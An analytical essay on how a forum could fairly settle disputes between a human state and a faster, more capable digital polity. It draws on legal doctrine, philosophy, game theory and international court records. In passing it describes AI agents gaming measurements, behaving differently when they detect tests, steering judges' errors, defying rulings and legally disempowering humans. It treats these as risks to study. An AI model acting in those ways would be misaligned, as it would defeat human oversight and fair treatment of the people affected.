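# Adjudicating disputes between parties of vastly unequal speed and intelligence

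## What would such a dispute look like, and what would make its settlement fair?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an artificial intelligence with experiences, desires and the power to decide for itself, or a faithful software copy of a human brain. If many such minds governed themselves within their own jurisdiction, they would form a digital polity alongside the human one. The two polities would trade, sign treaties and sometimes have disputes. Human states take some of their disputes to a forum, which is any body that hears and decides them, such as a court or an arbitration panel. Could a forum decide fairly if one party thinks far faster and argues far better than the other, and perhaps better than the judges?

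No forum exists for such disputes, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematical results about what a weak judge can verify, experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger AI systems argue, and the record of human courts in cases between badly matched parties.

### An invented case

Suppose a human state supplies electricity to a digital polity under a treaty, and one winter it cuts the supply for 40 hours. The digital polity claims damages. The state replies that the digital polity sent it false demand forecasts. The evidence for either side is in computer logs, most of which are on the digital polity's machines and nearly all of which are in a form that few humans can read.

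The digital polity is the stronger side here, meaning the party that argues better, thinks faster or predicts others better. A fair forum must be able to find for either party, because the stronger side may be right or wrong. The digital polity's forecasts may have been honest and the state may have mismanaged its grid, or the forecasts may have been false, in which case the digital polity can make the falsehood look like a rounding error.

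Suppose the digital polity does 1,000 years of thinking in one calendar year. Ordinary court timetables would then seem very odd to it.

| Calendar time | Thinking time at a speed ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One minute | about 17 hours |
| One hour | about six weeks |
| One day | about 2.7 years |
| 40 hours (the power cut) | about 4.6 years |
| 30 days | about 82 years |
| Four years | 4,000 years |

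If a judge adjourns from Tuesday to Wednesday so that the state's engineers can finish reading a log file, the claimant gets about 2.7 years to prepare. A four-year case lasts 4,000 years for the claimant. The injury is also hard to describe. Minds that stopped when the power stopped did not experience those 4.6 years and lost whatever thinking they would have done, while minds on backup power lived through 4.6 years of rationing. A claim for damages would have to distinguish between these two injuries.

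The figure of 1,000 is best read as a working assumption. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They base this on processor clocks ticking millions of times faster than neurons fire, which is weak evidence about minds because nobody knows how many clock ticks a humanlike thought would need. The table also assumes that experienced time rises in step with computing speed, which *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) puts forward only tentatively. Shulman and Bostrom expect speed to rise almost in proportion to spending at first, with each further increase costing more as speeds near the limits of the technology, so a digital polity might well run only its lawyers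 at high speed.

The humans, meanwhile, do not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about a century of technical progress squeezed into a decade, compares living through change at ten times the normal pace to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At a speed ratio of 1,000, people would be awake for one minute a day. Institutions lag as well. The paper gives the example of the US drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Fifteen days is 41 years to the digital polity, and court procedure has many similar notice periods.

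### What the stronger side could do with its strength

Four advantages matter in the electricity case:

- The digital polity can argue better, so the judges may hear a stronger case than the facts deserve.
- It can wait longer, if its members do not age and can pause themselves, though it is far from obvious that delay favours the faster party.
- It can predict the judges. With their past rulings and enough thinking time, it could try thousands of drafts against a model of each judge and file the one that works.
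- It can control evidence that others cannot check. The logs are on its machines, and a human expert may see only what its software displays.

Skill in argument and control of the evidence are separate advantages. A digital polity that honestly hands over every log still argues better than the state, and a party that argues poorly can still win if it owns the only readable copy of the logs.

Speed, intelligence, numbers and wealth are also separate sources of strength, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. People tend to lump them together when they picture a superior opponent.

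Speed is how much thinking a party gets done per calendar day. Rules about time can address a difference in speed, for example by giving the slower party longer deadlines or by making the faster party send representatives who work at human pace.

Intelligence determines which thoughts a party can have at all. A mind no cleverer than a decent human lawyer but running at 1,000 times human speed would arrive very well prepared, yet a human could in principle have written everything it files, and could check it given enough years. If the mind is instead much cleverer but runs at human pace, longer deadlines won't help a state whose lawyers would never find the flaw in an argument however long they looked. They need help with the thinking itself, either from an AI adviser or from a procedure that makes whoever argues one side's case expose the weak step in the other side's argument.

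Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds could come to vastly outnumber humans in a short time, because software can be copied exactly and quickly. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop anyone from winning elections with voting clones, perhaps by making the original share its vote with the copies. A forum would need a similar rule for evidence, under which ten thousand copies of one grid engineer, all with the same memory of the 40 hours, would count as one witness.

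A richer party can buy more experts, lawyers and hardware, and the usual remedy is legal aid or an order that the richer party pay. The more intelligent party may not be the richer one. But according to Shulman and Bostrom, digital minds will probably be cheaper to maintain than humans. A digital polity could therefore be poorer than the state and still find it easier to sustain a long case.

### Tests of fairness

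Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is a convenient statement of human law's well-developed idea of a fair hearing. It promises everyone a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by an independent and impartial tribunal. It was written for human litigants in national courts, so it would not bind a forum between polities, but it is still a useful checklist because judges have had to apply it to real complaints. We can draw on it to ask five things of a forum: an impartial judge, a hearing for both sides, equality of arms, accurate results, and reasons that the loser can accept.

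An impartial judge has no stake in the result and no leaning towards either party. Impartiality is hard to achieve when every available judge is either a human or a digital mind, and human judges may be biased against digital minds.

The *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, summarizes the Court's case-law as holding that the right to make submissions is effective only if the court duly considers them, and that each party must be able to comment on the evidence in an appropriate form and time, if necessary after an adjournment. Both requirements are hard to meet in the electricity case. If the digital polity's best argument depends on millions of log entries and the judges cannot follow it, they have not duly considered it, however patiently they listened. An adjournment, the usual remedy when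 a party needs more time to read, gives the faster party the equivalent of 2.7 years for each day it lasts.

Equality of arms means that each party gets a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, without a "substantial disadvantage" against the other. The European Court of Human Rights has found breaches where a time limit stopped running for only one party, and where one party had much better access to relevant information and considerable influence over the court's assessment. It found no breach in *Ali Riza v. Switzerland* (2021), although one side in practice had more time to prepare its reply. The case was fairly simple, and the applicant had already had many chances to state his position.

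The principle protects opportunity and does not require both sides to have equally good lawyers. In most of the breaches the registry lists, the court or the state created the inequality, for instance by refusing a witness or failing to pass on a document. *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) is closer to the electricity dispute because the inequality came from the parties' own resources. The litigants faced a far wealthier opponent, and the state breached the principle by denying them legal aid to offset that disadvantage.

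By analogy, a forum that gave the state and the digital polity identical deadlines could still be treating the state unfairly. *Ali Riza* suggests instead that it may be enough for the state to have ample time by its own clock. The analogy with legal aid seems better, because no human litigant could have complained of anything close to a 1,000-to-one gap in thinking time, and because the logs are complex. The Court also judges proceedings as a whole and allows other safeguards to offset a restriction on one side. So a forum has to offset the inequalities that could decide the case, but it need not equalise every resource, which would be hopeless here anyway.

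The accuracy of a forum's findings must be tested separately from the fairness of its procedure. Article 6 does not guarantee a favourable outcome, and the European Court generally leaves findings of fact to national courts, so a forum could respect every procedural right and still be wrong about the forecasts.

The Council of Europe lists a reasoned judgment among the rights that the European Court has read into Article 6, along with the duty to take both parties' cases fully and equally into account. *Hentrich v. France* (1994) gives an idea of how much reasoning is enough. The authority's explanation in that case was too brief and general for the person affected to mount a reasoned challenge. On this view, reasons are acceptable to the loser if the loser can check and contest them. The loser need not like them, since the Court gives weight to a litigant's misgivings only if they are objectively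 justified.

A very able judge may decide a case accurately but struggle to give reasons that both sides can accept. A losing state could not check a flawless proof from the logs that only digital minds can follow, while a losing digital polity might think that a judge who wrote a short judgment in plain language had missed the point. No drafting style will fully solve this problem if the true explanation is long and hard.

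### Why no trial is perfect

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. They differ in whether a right result exists independently of the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to reach it.

Perfect procedural justice has both an independent standard for a fair outcome and a method sure to achieve it. If several people want to share a cake equally, one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. He cuts equal slices because the others would take any larger one. Imperfect procedural justice has the standard but lacks the method, as in Rawls's example of a criminal trial. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely place a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair. But they must actually place the bets, since a distribution isn't fair merely because fair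 bets could have produced it.

A trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice because it has to establish whether the defendant committed the offence, a fact that was fixed before the trial began. Rules of evidence can make the right verdict more likely, but a court can follow them carefully and still convict an innocent person. Rawls expects good trial rules to give the right result "not always but at least most of the time".

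The electricity case has the same structure, because there are right answers to whether the forecasts were false and whether the treaty excuses the cut. A coin toss would treat the parties equally but ignore both questions. Letting one party divide a disputed asset and the other choose a share could settle who gets what, but it cannot establish who lied, and it protects the chooser only if the chooser can see what each share contains. The monetary value of 4.6 years of lost thinking might still belong to the pure kind. If no independent standard exists for it, fairness may require only that both sides freely agree on a valuation method beforehand and then follow it.

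When litigants are very unequal, miscarriages of justice can't be assumed to come from a chance combination of circumstances, as Rawls suggests, because the stronger side may be able to influence which errors occur. Suppose a forum hears 100 disputes between humans and a stronger party, each side is in the right in 50 of them, and the forum gets ten wrong. If five errors go against each side, each still wins 50. If the stronger side can steer the errors so that all ten go against the humans, it wins 60 and they win 40. The error rate is 10% either way, so a test of the forum's accuracy has to measure which side the errors favor as well as how many there are.

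### Fairness to both sides

Shulman and Bostrom approach this problem through the ethics of sharing resources. Digital minds might turn a given amount of resources into far more well-being than humans can, but they worry about either group taking everything and prefer a compromise. If digital minds had 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, the result would be nearly ideal by a utilitarian standard and still very good for humans, because the digital economy would be so large. The difficulty is finding an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other ex post", once the digital minds exist and humans are fewer and slower. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. That might preserve the arrangement as a whole, but it would not settle a dispute about what happened during a particular 40 hours.

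In later work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that trustworthy AI could arbitrate factual disagreements neutrally. This might make treaties workable that currently fail because they lack a clear standard for what counts as a breach. They also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Two distrustful parties could build one together, but that fails if one of them cannot detect a flaw the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less able party could build it and the more able party could inspect it, but that fails if the less able party cannot build one that is good enough. The state in the electricity case would face the same choice over the software that reads the logs.

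A fair settlement must protect the digital polity as well as the state, because the polity is the claimant and may have suffered a serious wrong. Shulman and Bostrom invoke two principles of non-discrimination, under which beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what material they run on or how they came into existence. Beings with equal status can still be subject to different rules. Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on the speech of superhumanly capable AIs to campaign finance laws, which can restrict billionaires without denying that they are people.

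Shulman and Bostrom also suggest testing special treatment by asking whether we would endorse the same measure for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. A fifty-page limit on each side's written argument passes easily, since human courts set similar limits for human lawyers. A rule excluding any argument too difficult for a human to have devised would be much harder to defend, because it might exclude the only correct account of why the lights went out.

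## Why would the stronger side come to court, and obey the ruling?

Suppose the forum hears the electricity case and finds that the digital polity's forecasts were false. It dismisses the claim and orders the polity to pay for the generating capacity that the state wasted because of them. There is no police force to enforce the order. If the polity ignores it, the state can protest, stop trading or fight, but against a much stronger opponent, each of these may leave the state worse off than going without the award.

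### Justice between unequals

In 416 BC Athens, the leading naval power in Greece, sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides reconstructs the talks in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. The Athenian envoys decline to discuss who is in the right, because right "is only in question between equals in power". The Melians then appeal to Athens' own interest, arguing that Athens may fall one day and will then want people in danger to be able to plead for fair treatment. The envoys reply that Athens accepts that risk. Melos refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

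Eleven years later Athens lost its own fleet. The historian Xenophon describes the citizens lying awake that night, afraid of suffering what they had done to the Melians. The Melians had been right about the danger, but this didn't protect them, because Athens had thought it remote. A digital polity that expects its lead over humans to keep growing would think it even more remote.

The philosopher David Hume turned the envoys' view into a theory. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need one another's restraint. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would be obliged to treat them gently out of humanity, but would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and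 they could own nothing. In a dispute with a digital polity, humans might be in the position of those creatures, able to hope for kindness but with no claim to bring to court.

But Hume's condition covers only creatures incapable of *all* resistance, and humans who run the power stations, or could wreck them, can still resist. Hume also says that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples they encountered tempted them to imagine that those peoples met this condition, and to abandon justice and even humanity. Stronger parties are apparently quick to decide that the weaker party is helpless, so humans have reason to make their remaining bargaining power easy to see.

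### Sharing a law with the strong

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the weak can be safe without being able to resist. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) argues that if you had to retire to a foreign country, you would look for cheap goods, some company, and a law that stopped people from robbing you. You would hardly check whether its people answered survey questions about their values as you do. He thinks that once machines are vastly more capable than people, humans will be like those retirees, with few skills to sell, and will live off what they own. He expects them to do well if the machines keep the peace with humans under the same law that they use among themselves.

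The analogy has a weak point. Workers who respect retirees' savings mostly have retired parents, and they expect to retire themselves, whereas no digital mind expects to become a human.

One objection is that superintelligent minds could keep an excellent law of property and contract among themselves and exclude humans from it. Human societies have done this to minorities. A historian quoted in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. But exclusion can be expensive. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not get it back, and they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants.

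*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, works out when such an exclusion would succeed. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated, so that anyone strong enough to rob the weak faces a stronger opponent. Two things keep this commitment stable without relying on kindness. First, conspirators have to recruit a majority before anybody reports them. Second, anyone who joins has to consider that after the majority loots one minority, they may be in the next. Compassion and conformity also hold human societies together, but machines may not have them to the same degree.

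The essay argues that this protection can fail where there is an obvious dividing line. If every digital mind expects all the others to side against humans, they can act together without conspiring. And if no other dividing line is as clear, looting humans sets no precedent that would worry anyone else. The essay therefore expresses hope for a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, with plenty of trade and friendship between them. It warns against giving humans and digital minds separate legal systems, "like foreign nations".

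Two polities would have separate legal systems. A joint forum could partly make up for this if it also heard disputes among digital minds, under the same rules and with the same judges. Defying a ruling in favour of humans would then weaken a court that digital minds relied on for protection from one another. This works only if there are several digital powers that need such protection. A reader commenting on Hanson's post made much the same point, saying that people fear a single centralised power, so the law would need a way to prevent one. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that a party stronger than everyone else combined need not worry about the law.

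### What humans could still sell

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look to trade as a way to keep humans and AIs safe from each other. They start with a game where each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have had by ignoring each other.

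A treaty not to attack each other would not solve this, because after a serious breach there might be no court and no one left to sue. Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein assume that each such bargain earns each side 3 per round and that an attack ends all further rounds. After 1,667 rounds, a side has earned more from peaceful trade than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

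They ignore discounting in this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only of a patient player. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, 3 per round adds up to at most 3/(1−δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999 the total never passes 3,000. The volume of trade also matters a great deal, because rounds may come quickly. With a thousand bargains a year, 0.9994 per bargain is only about 0.55 per year, so even a party that cared only a little more than half as much about next year as about this one would keep trading.

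Even then, mutual attack remains stable, since a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Both sides would prefer to cooperate, but each needs to know that the other intends to. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help each side signal that intention. This gives the stronger side a reason to come to court even over minor matters, because turning up and paying a small award is a fairly cheap way to show that it means to go on trading.

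Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why digital minds could gain from trading with humans even if they did everything better. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire even clumsy humans to look after its servers, because people don't need specialised AI chips to live.

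AIs do need energy. If energy is what limits the AI, Salib and Goldstein say the argument fails, and the AI does best to seize the power supply and let humans starve. This is a problem for the state in the electricity case, because the power stations that give it leverage today are also what a digital polity short of energy would most like to own. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very powerful AI would escape the shortage, perhaps by helping to build fusion reactors, but this is a guess about technology.

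They also accept that cooperation ends at the extreme, with an AI that could win a war with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Short of that, fighting destroys things that both sides want. In their example, war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more. If the odds were 90:10, the stronger side would expect 72% and the weaker 8%. A court that divided everything equally might then be fair and still provoke a war, because the stronger side could expect more from fighting. Most disputes are about far less, and nobody would fight a war over 40 hours of electricity, but the example suggests that a court should not be asked to decide how to divide everything.

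This may carry over less well to two polities. Salib and Goldstein are writing about AIs that live under human law, where judges and police follow the statutes, and they stress that this is not anarchy. Two self-governing polities would be much closer to anarchy. For relations between states, they cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. That is encouraging but far from conclusive, because peace also makes trade easier.

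### When obedience pays

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a single ruling. Let g be what a party gains by defying it, for example the damages it doesn't pay. Let b be what continued dealings are worth to that party in each period, over and above what it could get without the other side. If it obeys, it gives up g now and receives b next period, b in the period after that, and so on. If it defies the ruling, it keeps g and the dealings stop. Weighting each period by δ relative to the one before, the future dealings are worth bδ + bδ² + bδ³ + …, so the party obeys if

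g ≤ b·δ/(1−δ),

which is the same as δ ≥ g/(g+b). With g fixed at 20, the required patience rises quickly as b falls.

| Value of dealings per period (b) | Least weight on the next period (δ) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 |

The party obeys if its discount rate per period is no more than b/g. At b=1 that limit is 5%, an ordinary return; at b=0.1 it is 0.5%. Obedience thus weakens as humans have less to offer, even if the digital polity's character stays the same.

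The stronger side can lose its reason to obey while it still needs humans, if it expects to stop needing them. If dealings with humans are worth 1 a year to a digital polity that expects to manage without them in ten years, the whole future relationship is worth at most 10. The polity will then defy a ruling that would leave it 20 worse off, however patient it is. Salib and Goldstein note that their own result requires a game with no known last round.

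Speed may matter too, depending on how minds that run fast discount the future. Suppose that a digital mind discounts by experienced time and lives through 1,000 years in each calendar year. To give the next calendar year a weight of 0.952, it would have to discount each experienced year by only about 0.005%. Minds that never age might be that patient, but nobody knows.

The formula also puts the weaker side at a disadvantage. If humans came to depend on the digital polity for medicine and technology, their b would be enormous, and they would obey almost any ruling rather than lose access. A forum that relied on continued dealings alone would therefore constrain humans far more than the digital polity, even if its judges were fair.

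The stronger side is more likely to obey if disputes are settled while they are small, or if both parties lodge money with a third party before any dispute arises, so that there is little to gain from defiance. Other polities could also raise b by refusing to deal with anyone who ignores a ruling. Ordering the loser to pay 20 in twenty instalments does little good, since a party that refuses the first instalment saves the rest as well. The formula holds only if the threatened break would happen, and a state that depends on the trade may lose too much by carrying out its threat.

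### Fear of sanctions, or acceptance of law

All of this assumes that the stronger side calculates the consequences of obeying. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) contrasts two traditions in legal philosophy. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined a legal duty as a command backed by a threat of harm, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences. H. L. A. Hart thought this left out the "internal point of view" that people take in a working legal system. They use the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, so they follow the rules even when nobody is watching.

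Sanctions look unreliable against very capable AI agents. Kolt points out that such agents may become impossible to disable, and that their motives may differ so much from ours that penalties fail to deter them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that a penalty deters only if it falls on whoever did the wrong. In its fictional example, a swarm of AI agents tries to improve a family's internet connection and ends up using a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that approved the route.

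One proposed remedy is the "A-corp", a company run by AIs that can own property and be sued, and that acts only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would try not to lose them in court. The law would require an A-corp to have human owners, whereas a self-governing digital polity would have none. But the polity should likewise answer for its members' conduct as a single body and keep assets where a court can seize them.

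Acceptance of the law would be far better than fear, because it would still work when b had fallen almost to zero. Kolt treats it as an open question whether anyone can design AI agents that accept law in Hart's sense. Getting them to follow instructions reliably is already hard. They tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, and current models often detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A digital polity that has obeyed every minor ruling might therefore accept the law, or it might defy a ruling once it had enough to gain.

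A party that sincerely accepts the law could still disobey a ruling out of respect for the law. If it reads the law better than the judges do, it will sometimes conclude, perhaps correctly, that they have misapplied it. Human legal systems deal with this by making a final judgment binding even if it is mistaken, and the digital polity would have to accept that rule as well as the law itself.

Kolt also worries that AI agents will increasingly write and interpret the law. Corporations gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends. Digital minds could do the same, and the law could become too complex for humans to take part in. Kolt calls this "legal disempowerment". The digital polity might then obey every ruling, but under laws that humans neither wrote nor understood.

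### Small states against great powers

International courts have no police either, so small states' cases against great powers test whether a stronger party will obey without being forced to. The test is imperfect because great powers are richer and better armed than small states, but no more intelligent.

| Dispute | Ruling | What the smaller state won | What the larger state did |
|---|---|---|---|
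| Nicaragua v. United States | International Court of Justice (ICJ), June 1986, about 26 months after filing | A finding that the US had used force unlawfully and owed reparations | Left the case and paid nothing |
| Antigua and Barbuda v. United States | World Trade Organization (WTO), April 2005, two years after the complaint | A finding that US limits on foreign online gambling broke trade rules | Kept the limits |
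| Philippines v. China | Arbitral tribunal, July 2016, three and a half years after filing | A finding that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea | Took no part and rejected the award |
| Mauritius and the United Kingdom | ICJ advisory opinion, February 2019, 20 months after the UN's request | An opinion that the UK must give up the Chagos Islands | Missed the UN's deadline, then signed a treaty in May 2025 |

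Nicaragua complained to the International Court of Justice that the United States had mined its harbours and armed the Contra rebels. The US Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 the day after Nicaragua filed, so domestic politics probably did more than the Court to stop it. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part. Later that year it withdrew its general consent to be sued there. Two days before the Court ruled for Nicaragua, the House of Representatives approved $100 million in aid for the Contras. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Congress ended military aid to the rebels in 1988, after Central American governments had agreed a peace plan, and it's hard to say whether the judgment helped. Nicaragua had asked for at least $370 million,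 but in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim because it was under economic pressure and wanted good relations with Washington.

Antigua's case comes closest to an experiment on the repeated-dealing condition. The United States argued that it was protecting public morals, but it could not show that it treated foreign and domestic operators of online horse-race betting alike. Rather than open the market, it moved in 2007 to withdraw its commitment on gambling, which obliged it to negotiate compensation with affected trading partners. It reached agreements with the European Union, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua, which had brought the case. The same law applied to all of them, but Antigua had fewer than 100,000 people and the United States would hardly have noticed losing its trade.

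WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate, but only up to $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion it had asked for. Taxing American imports would mainly have hurt the islanders who bought them, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. WTO members formally authorised this in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint. Antigua had still not retaliated by 2018, when it was again asking for a settlement.

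China had agreed to compulsory settlement of many maritime disputes when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, so the tribunal could go ahead without it. China called the award null and void and kept its bases on the artificial islands it had built. Filipino fishermen did return to Scarborough Shoal, a rich fishing ground, in October 2016, as the award entitled them to. But they returned after the new Philippine president had visited Beijing and set the award aside, so the concession looks like the result of a bargain. It did not last. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard cut away a floating barrier that China had laid at the shoal. The award's main value to the Philippines has been diplomatic, since other governments now cite it against China's claims.

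The Chagos case went better for the smaller party. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not sue at the ICJ, because Britain's consent to the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth countries, so it persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which isn't binding. In May 2019 the Assembly voted 116 to 6 to give Britain six months to leave, but Britain let the deadline pass. In 2021 a law-of-the-sea tribunal, hearing a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, treated Mauritian sovereignty as settled. Britain opened negotiations in 2022, and later said that further legal challenges could threaten the operation of the base.

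Britain signed the treaty six years to the day after the Assembly's vote. Mauritius would get sovereignty, and Britain would keep the base for 99 years at an average of about £101 million a year. Britain seems to have agreed both because repeated rulings in different forums made it harder to hold out, and because the lease made it much easier to comply by letting Britain keep what it valued most. But the treaty takes effect only on ratification, and even a losing state that is willing to comply may need a stronger ally's consent. President Trump, whose government had at first welcomed the deal, denounced it in January 2026.

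A great power can also disable the court. The WTO's Appellate Body needed three members to hear an appeal from a trade ruling. The United States objected to how the body interpreted the rules and blocked new appointments under presidents of both parties. In December 2019 the membership fell to one. Since then, a government that loses before a WTO panel has been able to appeal to a body that cannot sit, which stops the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union and a group of other members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only those who join. A forum between polities should at least not let one party disable it by withholding a vote.

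Prior consent mattered in all these disputes. The Philippines got a ruling because China had already agreed to be bound, while Mauritius had to seek an advisory opinion through the UN General Assembly because Britain had not. This suggests that humans should seek a digital polity's consent early, while the two sides are closer in strength and neither knows which disputes will arise. Early consent would not guarantee obedience, as China's rejection of the ruling shows, but it would stop the stronger side from choosing which cases to accept.

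Famous failures are a biased sample, because rulings that everyone obeys attract little attention. Broader studies have found more compliance. Constanze Schulte (2004), in *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reviewed the Court's record case by case and found that states had carried out most of its judgments and seldom openly defied them. Aloysius Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, found substantial compliance with nearly all of its more recent judgments. Bruce Wilson (2007), who directed the WTO's legal affairs division, reported that members had complied with most adverse trade rulings.

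These studies are also biased, because states often choose which disputes to bring and which courts to accept. In *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argue that the ICJ works best where both states want an agreed answer more than they want to fight, as in many border disputes. Such rulings need almost no enforcement. A digital polity might obey them for the same reason, for instance when a court decides which of two technical standards should govern the exchange of power forecasts. The good overall record is less reassuring about an order to pay heavily for having lied about those forecasts. The much smaller number of cases in which a great power lost something it wanted to keep are a better guide to whether the polity would obey that order.

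## What does investor-state arbitration show about unequal parties?

Investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor brings a claim against a state, usually under an investment treaty, has much stronger enforcement than the International Court of Justice. A company that wins can ask courts in well over a hundred countries to seize the losing government's commercial property. Because the loser will often have to pay, it matters a great deal whether the right party won. There are also many cases to learn from. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, knew of 1,463 under treaties by the end of 2025 (*Update on investor–State arbitrations*, 2026).

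### From a treaty to a payment

Suppose a state cancels a foreign company's mining licence. Years earlier, it signed a treaty with the company's home state, and each promised to treat the other's investors fairly and compensate them for expropriation. Most such treaties include a standing offer to arbitrate with any investor they cover. The company accepts the offer by filing a claim, so the state has consented before it knows who will sue or why. The company has usually promised nothing under the treaty, and the state can rarely bring a claim of its own. That may change, because negotiators at UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, agreed in early 2026 on a broad scope for counterclaims, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow*.

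Many of these claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. It has no permanent judges. The company typically names one arbitrator, the state names another, and the two sides try to agree on a president. If they can't, ICSID chooses one.

The company then files a long written argument with its documents, witness statements and expert reports. The state responds with its own, and each side usually files once more. Either side can ask the tribunal to order the other to hand over documents. The state may also object that the treaty doesn't cover the dispute, and the tribunal sometimes decides this first. At the hearing, which often lasts a week or two, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses and experts. The tribunal later issues a written award with reasons.

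Neither side can appeal on the ground that the tribunal misread the evidence. The loser of an ICSID case can ask a new committee of three to annul the award, but only for defects such as a corrupt arbitrator, a serious breach of basic procedure or a failure to give reasons. Outside ICSID, the loser can ask the courts of the country where the arbitration is legally seated to set the award aside, usually on similarly narrow grounds. If the award stands and the state doesn't pay, the company can look for state property to seize abroad, which may include commercial assets but not embassies.

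### Who wins, and what it costs

ICSID had 363 cases under way in the year to June 2026, its highest number ever, and 60 of them were new. These figures come from *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), a summary of ICSID's data by the law firm HSF Kramer. The summary also compares outcomes with the year before.

| Outcome at ICSID | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or discontinued (share of concluded cases) | 21% | 37% |
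| Claim upheld at least in part (share of decided cases) | 57% | 37% |
| All claims rejected on the merits (share of decided cases) | 24% | 40% |
| No damages (share of decided cases) | 51% | 70% |

The swing towards states involves few cases. Tribunals awarded damages in 11 cases, or 30% of those they decided, so they decided about 37. A 20-point fall in the investors' success rate therefore represents about seven cases. Over ICSID's whole history, 55% of decided cases have ended without damages, and about two-thirds of the awards of damages have been for half the claim or less.

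Investors don't win every case, but win rates are a poor measure of fairness because investors choose which claims to bring and many claims settle. If a state pays to settle a bad claim because it can't afford to fight, the settlement doesn't appear as a loss in the win rates.

*Costs, Damages and Duration in Investor-State Arbitration* (Hodgson, Kryvoi and Hrcka, 2021) puts average costs at about $6.4 million for investors and $4.7 million for states, plus about $1 million for the tribunal. Cases typically took four years or more. Investors outspent states by about a third on average, which is a modest gap compared with a speed ratio of 1,000. But the same bill is a much heavier burden for a small ministry than for a multinational.

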